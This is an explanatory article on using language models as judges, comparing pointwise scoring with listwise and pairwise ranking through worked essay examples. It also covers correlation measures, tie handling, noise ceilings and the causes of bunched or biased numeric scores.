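# Scoring or ranking items with a language model: which agrees better with a reference ordering

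## What is the difference between scoring items and ranking them?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to respond to text from a user, called the prompt. People now use these models to grade student essays, conference paper submissions, search results, and the answers of other language models. A model used this way is called a judge, and it can grade items in two basic ways. In numeric scoring, also called pointwise judging, the judge receives one item at a time and gives it a number on a fixed scale. In list ranking, or listwise judging, the judge receives several items together and orders them from best to worst.

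Scoring and ranking both produce an order of the items, so an investigator can compare each order with a reference ordering, meaning one taken as correct, and see which is closer.

### Ten essays, two prompts

Suppose a teacher has ten short essays, A to J, on whether schools should ban phones. For numeric scoring the teacher sends ten separate prompts, one per essay:

> Score the essay below from 1 to 5.
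> 5: clear position, strong reasons, almost no language errors
> 4: clear position, good reasons, few errors
> 3: a position with thin reasons, or frequent errors
> 2: unclear position, little support
> 1: no position, or unreadable
> Reply with the number only.
> [text of one essay]

For list ranking the teacher sends one prompt:

> Below are ten essays, labelled A to J. Put them in order from best to worst, considering position, reasons and language. Use every label once, in the form X > Y > Z.
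> [texts of all ten essays]

Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, used templates of this kind for search results. Their scoring prompt describes a level for every number; their plain ranking prompt has no scale at all. Say the teacher's ten numbers and one list come back like this:

| Essay | Score | Rank from score | List position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 5 |
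| C | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 9.5 | 10 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| G | 4 | 3.5 | 6 |
| H | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| I | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| J | 2 | 9.5 | 9 |

To get ranks from scores, the teacher sorts the essays by score and gives tied essays the average of the places they fill. Four essays scored 4 and fill places two to five, so each gets a rank of 3.5. The ranked list needs no conversion because its positions are already ranks.

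Ten essays make 45 pairs. The scores leave ten pairs tied and order the other 35. How ties are counted matters a good deal when measuring agreement. The list orders all 45 pairs, whether or not the judge had any real reason to put C above A. The scores and the list conflict on one pair, because B scored lower than G but ranks above it in the list.

Unlike its score, an essay's position in the list also depends on which other essays the teacher collected. If the teacher removes E, every other essay moves up a place, even though none of them has changed.

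### Pairs, and groups that get numbers

Pairwise comparison is list ranking with two items. The judge reads two essays and says which is better, and a procedure then combines many such answers into one order. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, used the simplest procedure, which sorts items by the number of comparisons each one won divided by the number it took part in. With ten essays and every pair shown in both orders, each essay takes part in 18 comparisons, and one that wins 14 of them has a win rate of 0.78. This takes 90 calls to the model, compared with ten for scoring the essays and one for ranking them as a list.

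Showing each pair in both orders guards against a judge that favours whichever item comes first. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, a method for grading essays by comparison, gave the judge the essay question, the marking guide and two essays, and let it answer "Essay 1", "Essay 2" or "tie". If the two presentation orders produced conflicting answers, they recorded a tie. They sampled 5,000 pairs instead of comparing every pair, then fitted one strength per essay to predict the answers. Sorting the essays by strength gives the order. They used the formula of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into strengths, in which essay *i* beats essay *j* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)), where sᵢ and sⱼ are their strengths. The probability is one half when the strengths are equal and approaches 1 as sᵢ rises above sⱼ.

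In a mixed format, the judge sees a group of items but still scores each one. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, showed a judge papers in sets of five and asked for a score from 1 to 10 for each. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *BatchEval*, put ten texts in a prompt, allowed decimal scores, and averaged the scores over five rounds with reshuffled groups. They give the example of two texts that humans rate 2.2 and 1.8. A judge will probably give both a 2 if it scores them separately, but if it sees them together it can tell that one is slightly better and score it higher. One method in *AuthorityBench* (2026) scores items in pairs and ranks them by their average score across all their pairings. Godfrey and colleagues asked for both a rank and a score for each of twenty documents.

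The literature uses these terms loosely. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts either a ranking or a set of scores as listwise output. The distinction matters because a judge scoring a group of essays can give four of them a 4, while one that must return an order has to place some above others.

### Where reference orderings come from

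Most reference orderings come from averaged human scores. Huang and Zhou averaged the reviewers' ratings for papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, and measured the reliability of those ratings with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between reviewers of the same paper. It was 0.327 for a single reviewer, so about two thirds of the variation in individual ratings was disagreement between reviewers. For the mean of a paper's roughly four reviewers, it was 0.663.

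Noise this large limits how well any judge can agree with the ratings. Huang and Zhou calculate that even a perfect judge would reach a Spearman's ρ (the correlation between two sets of ranks, from −1 to 1) of only about 0.815 with the averaged ratings. The limit rises to 0.951 on a sample of 232 papers they chose to cover the whole range of scores, because noise is less likely to reverse the order of papers whose scores are far apart. A single human reviewer's correlation with the mean of the others was 0.445. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports similarly limited agreement for spoken English, at 0.62 between one rater and the consensus. A correlation of 0.5 with a human reference is therefore not enough to tell whether a judge is doing badly or is about as good as a person.

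Essay collections differ in how finely their human marks can order the essays. In ASAP, a public set of 12,978 school essays, two trained raters scored each essay, as Sunkavalli (2026) notes in *LLM Judges as Raters*. TOEFL11, a set of essays by learners of English, has only low, medium and high grades, so it cannot order two essays with the same grade. In the worst case, the human marks hold no usable order. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes a short essay task where this may have happened. Giving the judge example essays moved its scores towards the human average, but agreement on order stayed indistinguishable from zero. According to the paper, the cause may be the marking process as much as the judge.

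A reference ordering can also come from human comparisons. In comparative judgment, an established method in education, several assessors repeatedly judge which of two essays is better, and a model such as Bradley–Terry turns their preferences into quality scores, as *Pair2Score* (2026) describes. For chatbots, the best-known collection of comparisons is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gathered about 30,000 such votes in a month, plus 3,000 from experts on a fixed set of questions. GPT-4 agreed with the human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other, so human comparisons are noisy too.

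A reference ordering can also come from outcomes rather than opinions. Huang and Zhou used citation counts as a second reference. But outcomes depend on more than quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, decided against ranking legal briefs by who won the case, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law is clearly on its side. They instead made a reference by prompting one model to write each legal document at three levels of quality.

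Scoring items against criteria and choosing between pairs are in effect two different definitions of quality, so neither can serve as a neutral standard for testing the other. In any comparison of the two formats, the reference ordering may favour a model that judges the same way the human raters did, whether by scoring or by comparing.

### Two literatures

Numeric judging and list ranking both became popular in 2023, in different fields. In March, *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) tested ChatGPT as a substitute for human evaluators of natural language generation (NLG), or machine-written text. Its judgments correlated well with human ones in most cases, though they varied with the wording of the prompt. In June, Zheng and colleagues published the paper that made "LLM-as-a-judge" a common phrase. They described single-answer grading and pairwise comparison as alternatives. They noted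 that pairwise comparison is hard to scale because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, and that single grades may miss small differences and are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

List ranking came from search. A search engine first fetches a rough set of candidates and then re-orders them, and only the order matters to the user. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (April 2023) gave the model a group of numbered passages and asked for output in the form [2] > [3] > [1], with no intermediate relevance scores. On nearly every test set, GPT-4 prompted this way beat the best systems trained on human relevance labels. A second group independently proposed the same idea within two weeks.

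The belief that language models compare items better than they score them has its roots in a 1927 observation by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they assign a value to one alone. Liusie and colleagues began from the same intuition, and their results seemed to support it. When asked to score a standard set of machine-written summaries, the best of their small open models reached correlations of only about 0.04 to 0.20 with human ratings, depending on the quality being rated. When asked to compare summaries, most of the models with three billion parameters or more reached 0.3 to 0.5. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-3.5 estimated difficulty with a ρ of 0.404 from pairwise comparisons and 0.183 from direct ratings, and a search study in which pairwise prompting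 beat pointwise methods by more than 10% on average.

Those early tests put scoring at a disadvantage, though. In search, the scoring model could usually answer only yes or no, which gave it two levels for sorting a hundred documents. In text grading, many of the models were small. Liusie and colleagues noted that ChatGPT was far better at scoring than their own models, and guessed that the ability to score appears only in larger models. Shibata and Miyamura's results fit that guess in part. On the ASAP essays, comparing instead of scoring raised quadratic weighted kappa by 0.476 with the small Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.194 to 0.670) and by 0.144 with GPT-4o (from 0.509 to 0.653). That measure also penalises scores at the wrong level, so it doesn't show how much of either gain came from better ordering. In 2025, Godfrey and colleagues still called the superiority of comparison the prevailing view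 in search, and they set out to test it against scorers with up to eleven levels.

### When an order is enough

Some tasks need only an order, such as search, picking the best of several draft answers, and collecting preferences for training a model. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes the last of these as the main use of pairwise judging. It assigns pointwise scoring to work that needs a calibrated level, such as grading against a marking guide or giving feedback to students. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, an overview for practitioners, recommends comparing items for tone or persuasiveness and scoring them directly for policy violations or faithfulness to a source. Knowing which of two summaries is more faithful is of little help if both contain invented claims.

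Scores can put items in the right order and still be far from the reference scores. Adding 100 points to every essay's score leaves the order unchanged but changes which students pass. Sunkavalli measured such shifts among twelve judges scoring Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1000. Every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so the judges were nearly interchangeable by that measure, but the harshest and the most lenient differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. Scores also shifted by as much as 133 points from one version of a model to the next, which a school tracking its pupils from year to year could easily mistake for a change in their writing.

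Whether a task needs scores or a ranking can depend on its rules. A committee that must award ten grants among a hundred applicants needs only a ranking, which has to be accurate only around tenth place. If the committee may leave money unspent when the applications are poor, it also needs to know whether the tenth applicant is good enough, which it can't learn from a ranking alone.

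## How is agreement with a reference ordering measured, and what do ties do to it?

Suppose a panel of experienced teachers reads the ten essays about phones and agrees on a reference ordering, from best to worst: E, A, C, G, I, H, B, F, D, J. Whenever the model scored one essay higher than another, the panel also placed it higher, but the scores leave ten of the 45 pairs tied. The model's list orders all 45 pairs but gets five wrong by placing C above A, I above G, B above both G and H, and J above D.

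Whether five mistakes are worse than ten ties depends on how one measures agreement.

### Four measures

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, write it as the covariance of the ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations. Tied essays keep the averaged ranks they had in the earlier table. When neither ordering has ties, the formula simplifies to

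ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n³ − n)

where n is the number of essays and d is the difference between an essay's two ranks. For the list, the squared differences add up to 14, so ρ is 1 − 84/990 = 0.915. The scores need the full calculation, which gives 0.953. Using the short formula on tied ranks can overstate agreement badly. If nine of ten essays tie and the tenth is correctly placed, the short formula gives 0.64 and the full one 0.52.

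Kendall's τ-b counts pairs. If C is the number of pairs that both orderings place the same way round, and D the number they place opposite ways round, then

τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

N is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second orderings. The list gets (40 − 5)/45 = 0.778, and the scores get 35/√(35 × 45) = 0.882.

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order. It needs a rule for ties, and a common one gives half credit, the average a coin flip would earn. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a study of how judges from different companies rank the same systems, codes a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5. With half credit, the scores get (35 + 5)/45 and the list gets 40/45, so both come to 0.889. Chen and colleagues use a stricter rule that counts a judgment only if it matches the reference exactly,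 so a tie is wrong if the reference orders the pair.

| Measure | Scores | List |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.953 | 0.915 |
| Kendall's τ-b | 0.882 | 0.778 |
| Pair accuracy, half credit for ties | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Pair accuracy, exact match | 0.778 | 0.889 |

So the same scores and the same list can produce a win for scoring, a draw or a win for ranking.

Search researchers mostly use a fourth measure, NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results). It needs a relevance grade for each document. The TREC collections, a long-running series of public search tests, use grades from 0 to 3, as *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) notes. Each of the first ten results adds its grade divided by log₂(position + 1). A document therefore counts in full at the top, 63% in second place, 50% in third and 29% in tenth. Dividing the total by the highest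 total any order could reach gives a number between 0 and 1. (Some versions use 2^grade − 1 in place of the grade, which favours the best documents even more.)

If a query has one document of grade 3, one of grade 2, and nothing else relevant, the best possible total is 3 + 2 × 0.63 = 4.26. Swapping the top two gives 2 + 3 × 0.63 = 3.89, so NDCG@10 falls to 0.91. Swapping the documents in places 40 and 41 does not change NDCG@10.

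NDCG has no rule for tied scores, so whoever runs the test has to choose how to order tied documents. If the program leaves them in the order the search engine returned them, part of the judge's NDCG comes from the search engine's ranking.

The choice of measure affects real comparisons too. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* that the ranking of automatic translation metrics depends on how their agreement with people is measured. In Godfrey and colleagues' search tests, a list method had significantly higher NDCG@10 than scoring in 9 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. They also compared the quality of the scores themselves using AUROC, the chance that a relevant document scores above an irrelevant one, with half credit for ties. By AUROC, scores that the judge gave while ranking a list were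 significantly worse than separate scores in 15 combinations and significantly better in 10.

### The most a tied scorer can reach

The model's scores made no mistakes and still fell short of 1. How far ties alone can lower ρ follows from a short calculation.

The squared distances of the ranks 1 to n from their average add up to S = (n³ − n)/12. If t items tie and each gets the average of their ranks, the group's mean stays the same but the spread inside the group is removed, which reduces the sum to S′ = S − (t³ − t)/12.

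If the scorer is otherwise perfect, each tied group fills exactly the places that its members fill in the reference. Each shared rank is therefore the average of its members' reference ranks. Multiply each item's two distances from the average rank and add up the products, and the result is S′. So ρ = S′/√(S × S′) = √(S′/S), or

highest ρ = √(1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(n³ − n))

where the sum runs over the tied groups. The ten essays fell into groups of one, four, three and two, which gives 0 + 60 + 24 + 6 = 90. The ceiling is √(1 − 90/990) = 0.953, exactly what the scores reached. The matching ceiling for τ-b is the square root of the share of pairs that are not tied.

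| How ten essays fall across the scores | Σ(t³ − t) | Highest ρ | Highest τ-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 30 | 0.985 | 0.943 |
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 90 | 0.953 | 0.882 |
| 5, 5 | 240 | 0.870 | 0.745 |
| 7, 3 | 360 | 0.798 | 0.683 |
| 9, 1 | 720 | 0.522 | 0.447 |

A five-point scale lowers ρ very little if the judge uses all five points. When many items are spread evenly over k scores, the highest possible ρ approaches √(1 − 1/k²), which is 0.98 for five scores, 0.94 for three and 0.87 for two. Moving from five evenly used scores to eleven raises this maximum by less than 0.02.

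Ties lower the ceiling most when many items share one score. The formula cubes the size of each tied group, so one large group outweighs many small ones. A judge that gives nine essays an 85 and the tenth a 95 on a 100-point scale has the same ceiling as a judge that can only pass or fail essays and passes nine of the ten. Counting how many items received each score is therefore a better way to tell how much ties could be lowering agreement than counting the points on the scale.

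### When forcing an order helps

A judge that must return a list has to break its ties. In the mildest case in the table, there are five tied pairs and everything else is correct. Suppose the judge now orders each pair. If it orders all five correctly, every essay is in its true place and ρ = 1. Each wrong choice swaps two neighbours, which adds 2 to Σd² and lowers ρ by 12/990, or about 0.012, so with w wrong choices, ρ = 1 − 12w/990.

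Breaking the ties at random gets 2.5 of the five tied pairs wrong on average, for an expected ρ of 0.970, which is worse than the 0.985 from leaving them tied. To match 0.985, a judge forced to order the tied pairs can get at most 1.26 of them wrong on average, so it has to be right on about 75% of them.

The bar is so far above 50% because ρ squares errors. A tie puts each of two neighbouring essays half a place from its true rank, for a total squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The wrong order puts each a full place away, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2, four times as much as a tie.

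Other measures put the bar elsewhere:

| Measure | Ties kept | Coin flips (expected) | 3 of 5 right | 4 of 5 right | Share right needed to match ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy, tied pairs left out | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.978 | 100% |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.988 | 75% |
| Kendall's τ-b | 0.943 | 0.889 | 0.911 | 0.956 | 74% |
| Pair accuracy, half credit | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.978 | 50% |
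| Pair accuracy, exact match | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.978 | 0% |

A judge that orders three of the five close pairs correctly has some ability to tell them apart, but it would score higher on ρ and τ-b if it left them tied. Under half-credit pair accuracy, it gains by ordering them. Under exact match, even a judge that orders them by coin flip gains. The measure in the first row has the opposite fault, since a judge can score well by ordering only the easy pairs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that a GPT-5 judge, which often gave equal scores to answers to the same prompt, agreed with the reference on 67.6% of the pairs it separated, but on only 55.2% when ties counted as half.

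The 75% figure assumes a scorer that is perfect apart from its ties, and the break-even is lower for a less accurate one. If the scorer orders only 30 of the 40 untied pairs correctly, the break-even for τ-b falls from 74% to 62%. It also falls when the tied groups are large. Let c be the ceiling from the formula above, and r the correlation between the forced order and the reference inside a tied group. Forcing the order changes ρ from c to c² + r(1 − c²), which is higher if r is greater than c/(1 + c). With the five tied pairs, this threshold is almost exactly one half, which means ordering three in four of the pairs correctly. When nine of ten essays tie, a correlation of 0.34 among the nine is enough. A ranking therefore has to be better to improve on scores spread over the whole scale than to improve on badly bunched ones.

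Ties can also make a weak judge look better under τ-b. Huang and Zhou compared heavily tied direct scores for conference papers with ratings built from pairwise comparisons. Spearman's ρ with the human scores was similar for the direct scores (0.422) and the comparisons (0.410), but Kendall's τ was higher for the direct scores (0.351) than for the comparisons (0.285). If they used τ-b, the likely reason is that a weak judge would have ordered many of its tied pairs little better than chance, so leaving them tied hardly changes C − D but shrinks the denominator.

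The choice of correlation measure can also hide the benefit of averaging repeated scores. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) averaged between one and ten scores from GPT-4-Turbo for each text. Averaging more scores produced more distinct values. Agreement with people generally rose under the Pearson correlation and ρ when they compared individual texts, but stayed nearly flat under τ-b.

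### Ties in the reference

The ceiling formula applies whether the ties are in the model's output or in the reference. If human graders sort essays into three equal groups of low, medium and high, even a perfect strict list can't exceed a ρ of about 0.94 or a τ-b of about 0.82 with their grades. A scorer that gives the same three grades can reach 1. The gap is larger with exact-match accuracy, because about a third of the pairs are tied in the reference and a strict list can match at most the other two thirds.

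Is that fair to the list? It depends on whether a tie in the reference means that two items are equally good or only that the graders had too few grades to separate them. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, worked on machine translation, where experts mark the errors in each translation and two translations without errors are a genuine tie. They argued that a metric deserves credit for recognising this. Their measure of pair accuracy is

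(C + T_both) / N

where T_both is the number of pairs tied in both orderings. A pair tied in only one of them counts as a mistake. Since a metric with many decimal places almost never produces an exact tie, they added a step called tie calibration, which finds the score difference below which treating two translations as tied gives the best accuracy. That step is much less useful for a plain ranked list. The gap between neighbours is always one place, whether the two items are nearly identical or far apart.

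Gao and colleagues doubt that the argument carries over to ratings from 1 to 5, where two texts with the same rating may still differ in quality. For such references, it makes more sense to score a judge only on pairs that the graders did not tie.

Averaging also removes ties from a reference. In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, three people rate each summary from 1 to 5, so the average can take 13 values. With enough ratings, averaging makes even the coarsest scales usable. In *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025), experts graded answers from Russian-speaking language models as 0, 1 or 2 on most criteria. Individual answers tie constantly on such a scale, but the averages over many tasks and criteria still separated the models. This reference is fine for ranking the models, but it would be a poor test of whether a judge can order individual answers.

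Measured agreement also depends on whether the human scores are combined by mean or median. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compares model scores with human reviews for 50 conference papers. One model's ρ was 0.60 with the mean of the human scores and 0.51 with the median, a difference as large as many reported gaps between judging methods.

Ties hardly matter when a reference has many levels. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) studied the questionnaire scores that St. Louis uses to decide which homeless households get help first. For groups of 325 to 698 households, they broke the tied scores at random ten times, and the correlation between any two of the resulting orders was above 0.98. On average, two random tie-breakings of the same scores correlate at the square of the ceiling, so the ceiling here was about 0.99 or higher.

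### Pooled and within-group correlation

So far all the items have belonged to one set. Often there are many sets, such as several answers to each of a thousand questions, and an investigator can either pool everything into one correlation or compute one for each question and average them. The two can differ enormously. Here are three answers to each of three questions, ranked from 1 (best) to 9 by people and by a model's scores:

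| Question | Human ranks | Ranks from the model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Medium | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Hard | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

The model ranks the answers to each question in exactly the reverse order, so the within-group ρ is −1. The pooled ρ is 1 − 6 × 24/720 = 0.80, but all of that agreement arises because the model and the reference both give better marks to answers on easier questions.

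Pooling is especially misleading when comparing scores with lists. Suppose a second judge ranks the three answers to each question perfectly. Its list positions are 1, 2, 3 for every question, because a list doesn't show how one question's answers compare with another's. Pooling these positions gives a ρ of 0.32 with the human ranks, so the perfect lists would seem far worse than the scores that got every comparison backwards. A fair comparison computes agreement within each group the judge ranked, as Chen and colleagues do by default in their benchmark.

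Landesberg tested a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each and found that its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference when pooled across prompts, but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the pooled correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the original four apart. Five other judges, tested on a smaller sample, also had higher correlations pooled than within prompts, though both were high for the strongest, GPT-5.2 (0.87 and 0.70).

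Even the within-group correlation is only an indirect measure of how well a judge picks the best answer. Landesberg therefore also reports top-1 accuracy (how often the judge picks the best answer) and recovery (the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves). If four answers have true values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all tie for the top score, a random pick among them is worth 0.74 on average. The judge with the pooled correlation of 0.47 had a recovery of 21%.

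Pooled correlation has one advantage, which is stability. Gao and colleagues split the texts in six datasets into random halves and checked whether 32 automatic metrics ranked the same on both halves. Of the twelve measures they tried, pooled Pearson correlation gave the most consistent rankings. But differences between easy and hard questions are also stable, so a measure can be consistent without capturing what the user needs.

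If a judge gives every answer to a question the same score, the within-group correlation for that question is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Dropping such questions rewards a judge for giving equal scores wherever it is unsure. Deutsch and colleagues warned that a metric can exploit the handling of ties, and this is one way to do so. Pairwise accuracy with half credit for ties avoids the problem because a fully tied group gets 0.5.

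### Small samples

With few items, one mistake can change ρ a lot. If a judge orders ten essays perfectly except for putting the best one last, ρ is 0.45. The same mistake among a hundred essays leaves it at 0.94. Chance agreement is also common in small samples. The correlation between two unrelated orderings has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for ten items and 0.10 for about a hundred. The teacher in the essay example therefore can't tell which format is better from the gap between 0.953 and 0.915.

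This affects studies that use judges to rank language models, since there are usually only a few dozen models to rank. Salinas and colleagues tested judges of different sizes by using them to rank 26 models. A judge with 32 billion parameters reached a ρ of 0.90 and one with 72 billion reached 0.88, but the standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07 were too large to tell which was better. When they instead used the same number of judgments to count how often each judge agreed with people on individual comparisons, the results were 0.48 and 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.006. The larger judge's advantage was clear by this measure because many small comparisons provide more information about a judge than one short ranking.

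Even with 232 papers, Huang and Zhou's 95% confidence interval for the difference in ρ between direct scores and pairwise comparisons was wide, running from −0.13 to +0.15. Any comparison of formats needs a confidence interval for the difference itself, with both formats tested on the same items. Godfrey and colleagues computed theirs by repeatedly resampling the original queries and recalculating the difference each time.

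### Noise in the reference

Graders' errors limit how well any judge can agree with them, and this limit is called the noise ceiling. Suppose each reference score is the item's true quality plus an unrelated error. The reliability R of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from true quality. A judge whose scores matched true quality exactly would have a correlation of √R with the reference, because the errors are unrelated to quality. If R is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80, and a judge with a correlation of 0.72 reaches 90% of it. Huang and Zhou calculate their ceiling for conference papers in the same way.

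Averaging more graders raises the ceiling. If one grader has reliability R₁, the average of k graders has reliability kR₁/(1 + (k − 1)R₁). With R₁ = 0.4, the ceiling is 0.63 for one grader, 0.85 for four and 0.93 for ten. The formulas are exact for ordinary correlation and approximate for ρ. They treat whatever the graders share as true quality. If all the graders prefer long essays, that preference raises the reliability, and a judge with the same preference will agree with them more.

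This noise lowers the correlations of both formats by the same factor, so a true difference of 0.10 between them shrinks to 0.08 when the ceiling is 0.80. It does most harm to close pairs, which a scorer tends to tie but which must be ordered in a list. Suppose the essays in each of the five close pairs from the earlier example are so alike that the panel of teachers puts the better one first only 60% of the time. A judge that always knew which essay was better would then match the panel on only 60% of those pairs on average, which is below the 75% needed to beat a tie under ρ. A scorer that left the pairs tied would therefore usually get the higher correlation.

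## Why do a model's numeric scores bunch together, and what do they hide?

The ten essays about phones received only four different scores, and four of the essays got a 4. A judge may favour one essay over another and still give both the same score, because of the way language models produce numbers.

### From probabilities to a single digit

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. After reading the scoring prompt and an essay, it computes a value called a logit for every token it knows. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

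pₖ = e^(zₖ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zₖ is the logit of token k, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. The program running the model then picks one token. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely one. At higher temperatures, it samples, meaning it draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

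Suppose the model gives essays C and G these probabilities:

| Essay | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| G | 35% | 60% | 5% |

At a temperature of zero, essays C and G both get a 4. The teacher doesn't see that the model's second most likely score was 5 for C and 3 for G.

With sampling, the same essay can get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In the simplest task, labelling summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the source article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When the same models compared pairs of chatbot conversations, alpha was lower, at 0.27,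 0.51 and 0.56, so asking for comparisons did not remove the variation between runs. When the DeepSeek and Qwen models scored summaries from 1 to 5, they were fairly consistent on coherence and very inconsistent on fluency.

Turning sampling off makes the answers repeatable but no more accurate. In the labelling task, all three models were slightly less accurate with sampling off than in a single sampled run on average (79.2% against 79.4% for Qwen3-32B). A majority vote over the three sampled runs raised accuracy for all three models, to 80.6% for Qwen3-32B.

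### Why the choices fall on a few values

Models favour some numbers partly regardless of what they are scoring. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked models to rate the coherence of news summaries on a five-point scale, numbered from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. If the numbers were only labels, changing them would make no difference. But on the scale from 2 to 6, Llama-3.1-8B gave mostly 4s, while Qwen2.5-7B leaned towards 2, the lowest score available. Agreement with human ratings, measured by Spearman's ρ, also depended on the numbering:

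| Scale | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.384 | 0.452 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.309 | 0.468 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.313 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.336 |

No numbering was best for both models. Fujinuma reduced the problem with contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weighted share of a smaller model's log-probabilities from the main model's. Models from the same family tend to be biased toward the same numbers, so the subtraction cancels some of the shared bias. Contrastive decoding raised Qwen2.5-14B's average ρ across the four scales from 0.392 to 0.438. No model in the study had more than 14 billion parameters, and the bias was weaker in larger Qwen models, so the strongest current models' scores may depend less on the numbering.

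Larger models also give some scores much more often than others. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o score chatbot answers from 1 to 99. On average, it gave each multiple of 5 a probability of 0.036 and each number next to a multiple of 5 only 0.002. The 19 multiples of 5 together received about 68% of the probability, so the 99-point scale was not much finer than a 20-point one.

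Judge models also tend to give high scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a test of 12 judge models on answers to 5,000 prompts, in which scores clustered near the top of the scale and changed with the random seed. In *SAGER*, a system for recommending products and places, Tao, Lai and colleagues (2026) switched from scoring each candidate separately to ranking them as a list because the best candidates so often tied.

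The layout of the marking guide matters as well. A guide that describes each score is a kind of multiple-choice question, and models favour certain positions in the list of options. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight judges, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They listed the descriptions of five scores in ten different orders, so that every score appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignored position would pick each one 20% of the time. When judging news summaries, three of the judges chose as follows:

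| Judge | Picked the first option | Picked the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The teacher's prompt lists 5 first and 1 last, so GPT-OSS-20B would lean towards 5 and Gemma-3-27B towards 1 on every essay. Changing only the order of the options gave a different best answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also shifted the scores.

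Xu and colleagues then averaged each item's score over ten orders and compared the result with ten runs in one fixed order. Varying the order clearly improved correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, for example by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B on summaries. The gains came mainly with judges with a strong position bias. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and three orders gave about two thirds of the benefit of ten.

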